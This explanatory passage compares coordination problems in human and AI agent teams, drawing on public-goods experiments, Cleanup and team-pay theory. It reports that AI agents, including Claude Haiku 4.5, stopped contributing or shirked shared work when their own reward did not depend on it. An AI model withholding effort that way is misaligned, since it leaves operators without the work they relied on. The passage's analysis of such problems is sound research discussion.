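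Unstable preferences also make it harder to generalise about AI agents than about people. In the risk-free version of Huynh and colleagues' game, one sentence about its own payoff made Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stop contributing. An instruction is unlikely to change a human volunteer's behaviour so completely. If an experiment finds that a model is cooperative, the finding may therefore hold only for similar prompts.

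Some of these differences favour AI teams. A company can rarely afford an employee whose only job is to notice what others have missed. An operator could start a copy of an agent, assign it no tickets, and ask it to check the shared files for problems nobody owns. The gap between quiet and busy days in Wu and colleagues' benchmark suggests that such an agent would notice more, though they did not test this arrangement. The operator would still pay for the computing time and have to accept some false alarms.

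### What carries over

Despite these differences, AI agents still need to coordinate. A group of n members, whether people or programs, has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might have to exchange information or avoid getting in each other's way. Ten agents have 45 such pairs, and a hundred have 4,950. Latané and colleagues cite the psychologist Ivan Steiner, who used these links to explain lost output in rope pulling before later experiments showed that much of the loss came from reduced effort. Cursor's agents lost most of their output to a locking system, not to fatigue or laziness.

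The incentive problem also carries over to AI teams. Hintze and Adami's strategies had no feelings or social lives, yet they stopped contributing as soon as it brought them no net benefit. The learning agents in Cleanup likewise left the river dirty when their rewards came only from apples. Holmstrom's results on team pay follow from how a group divides its output, so they apply to any members that pursue their own reward and can hide their effort.

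Human research is therefore a better guide to remedies that change the structure of the task than to those that work through feelings, which agents may lack. Keeping teams small, reducing the number of links between members and making one member responsible are all structural changes, and the safety lead's success in the sepsis experiment supports the last of these. Praise, team spirit and public embarrassment depend on feelings, so an operator should test them on its own agents before relying on them.
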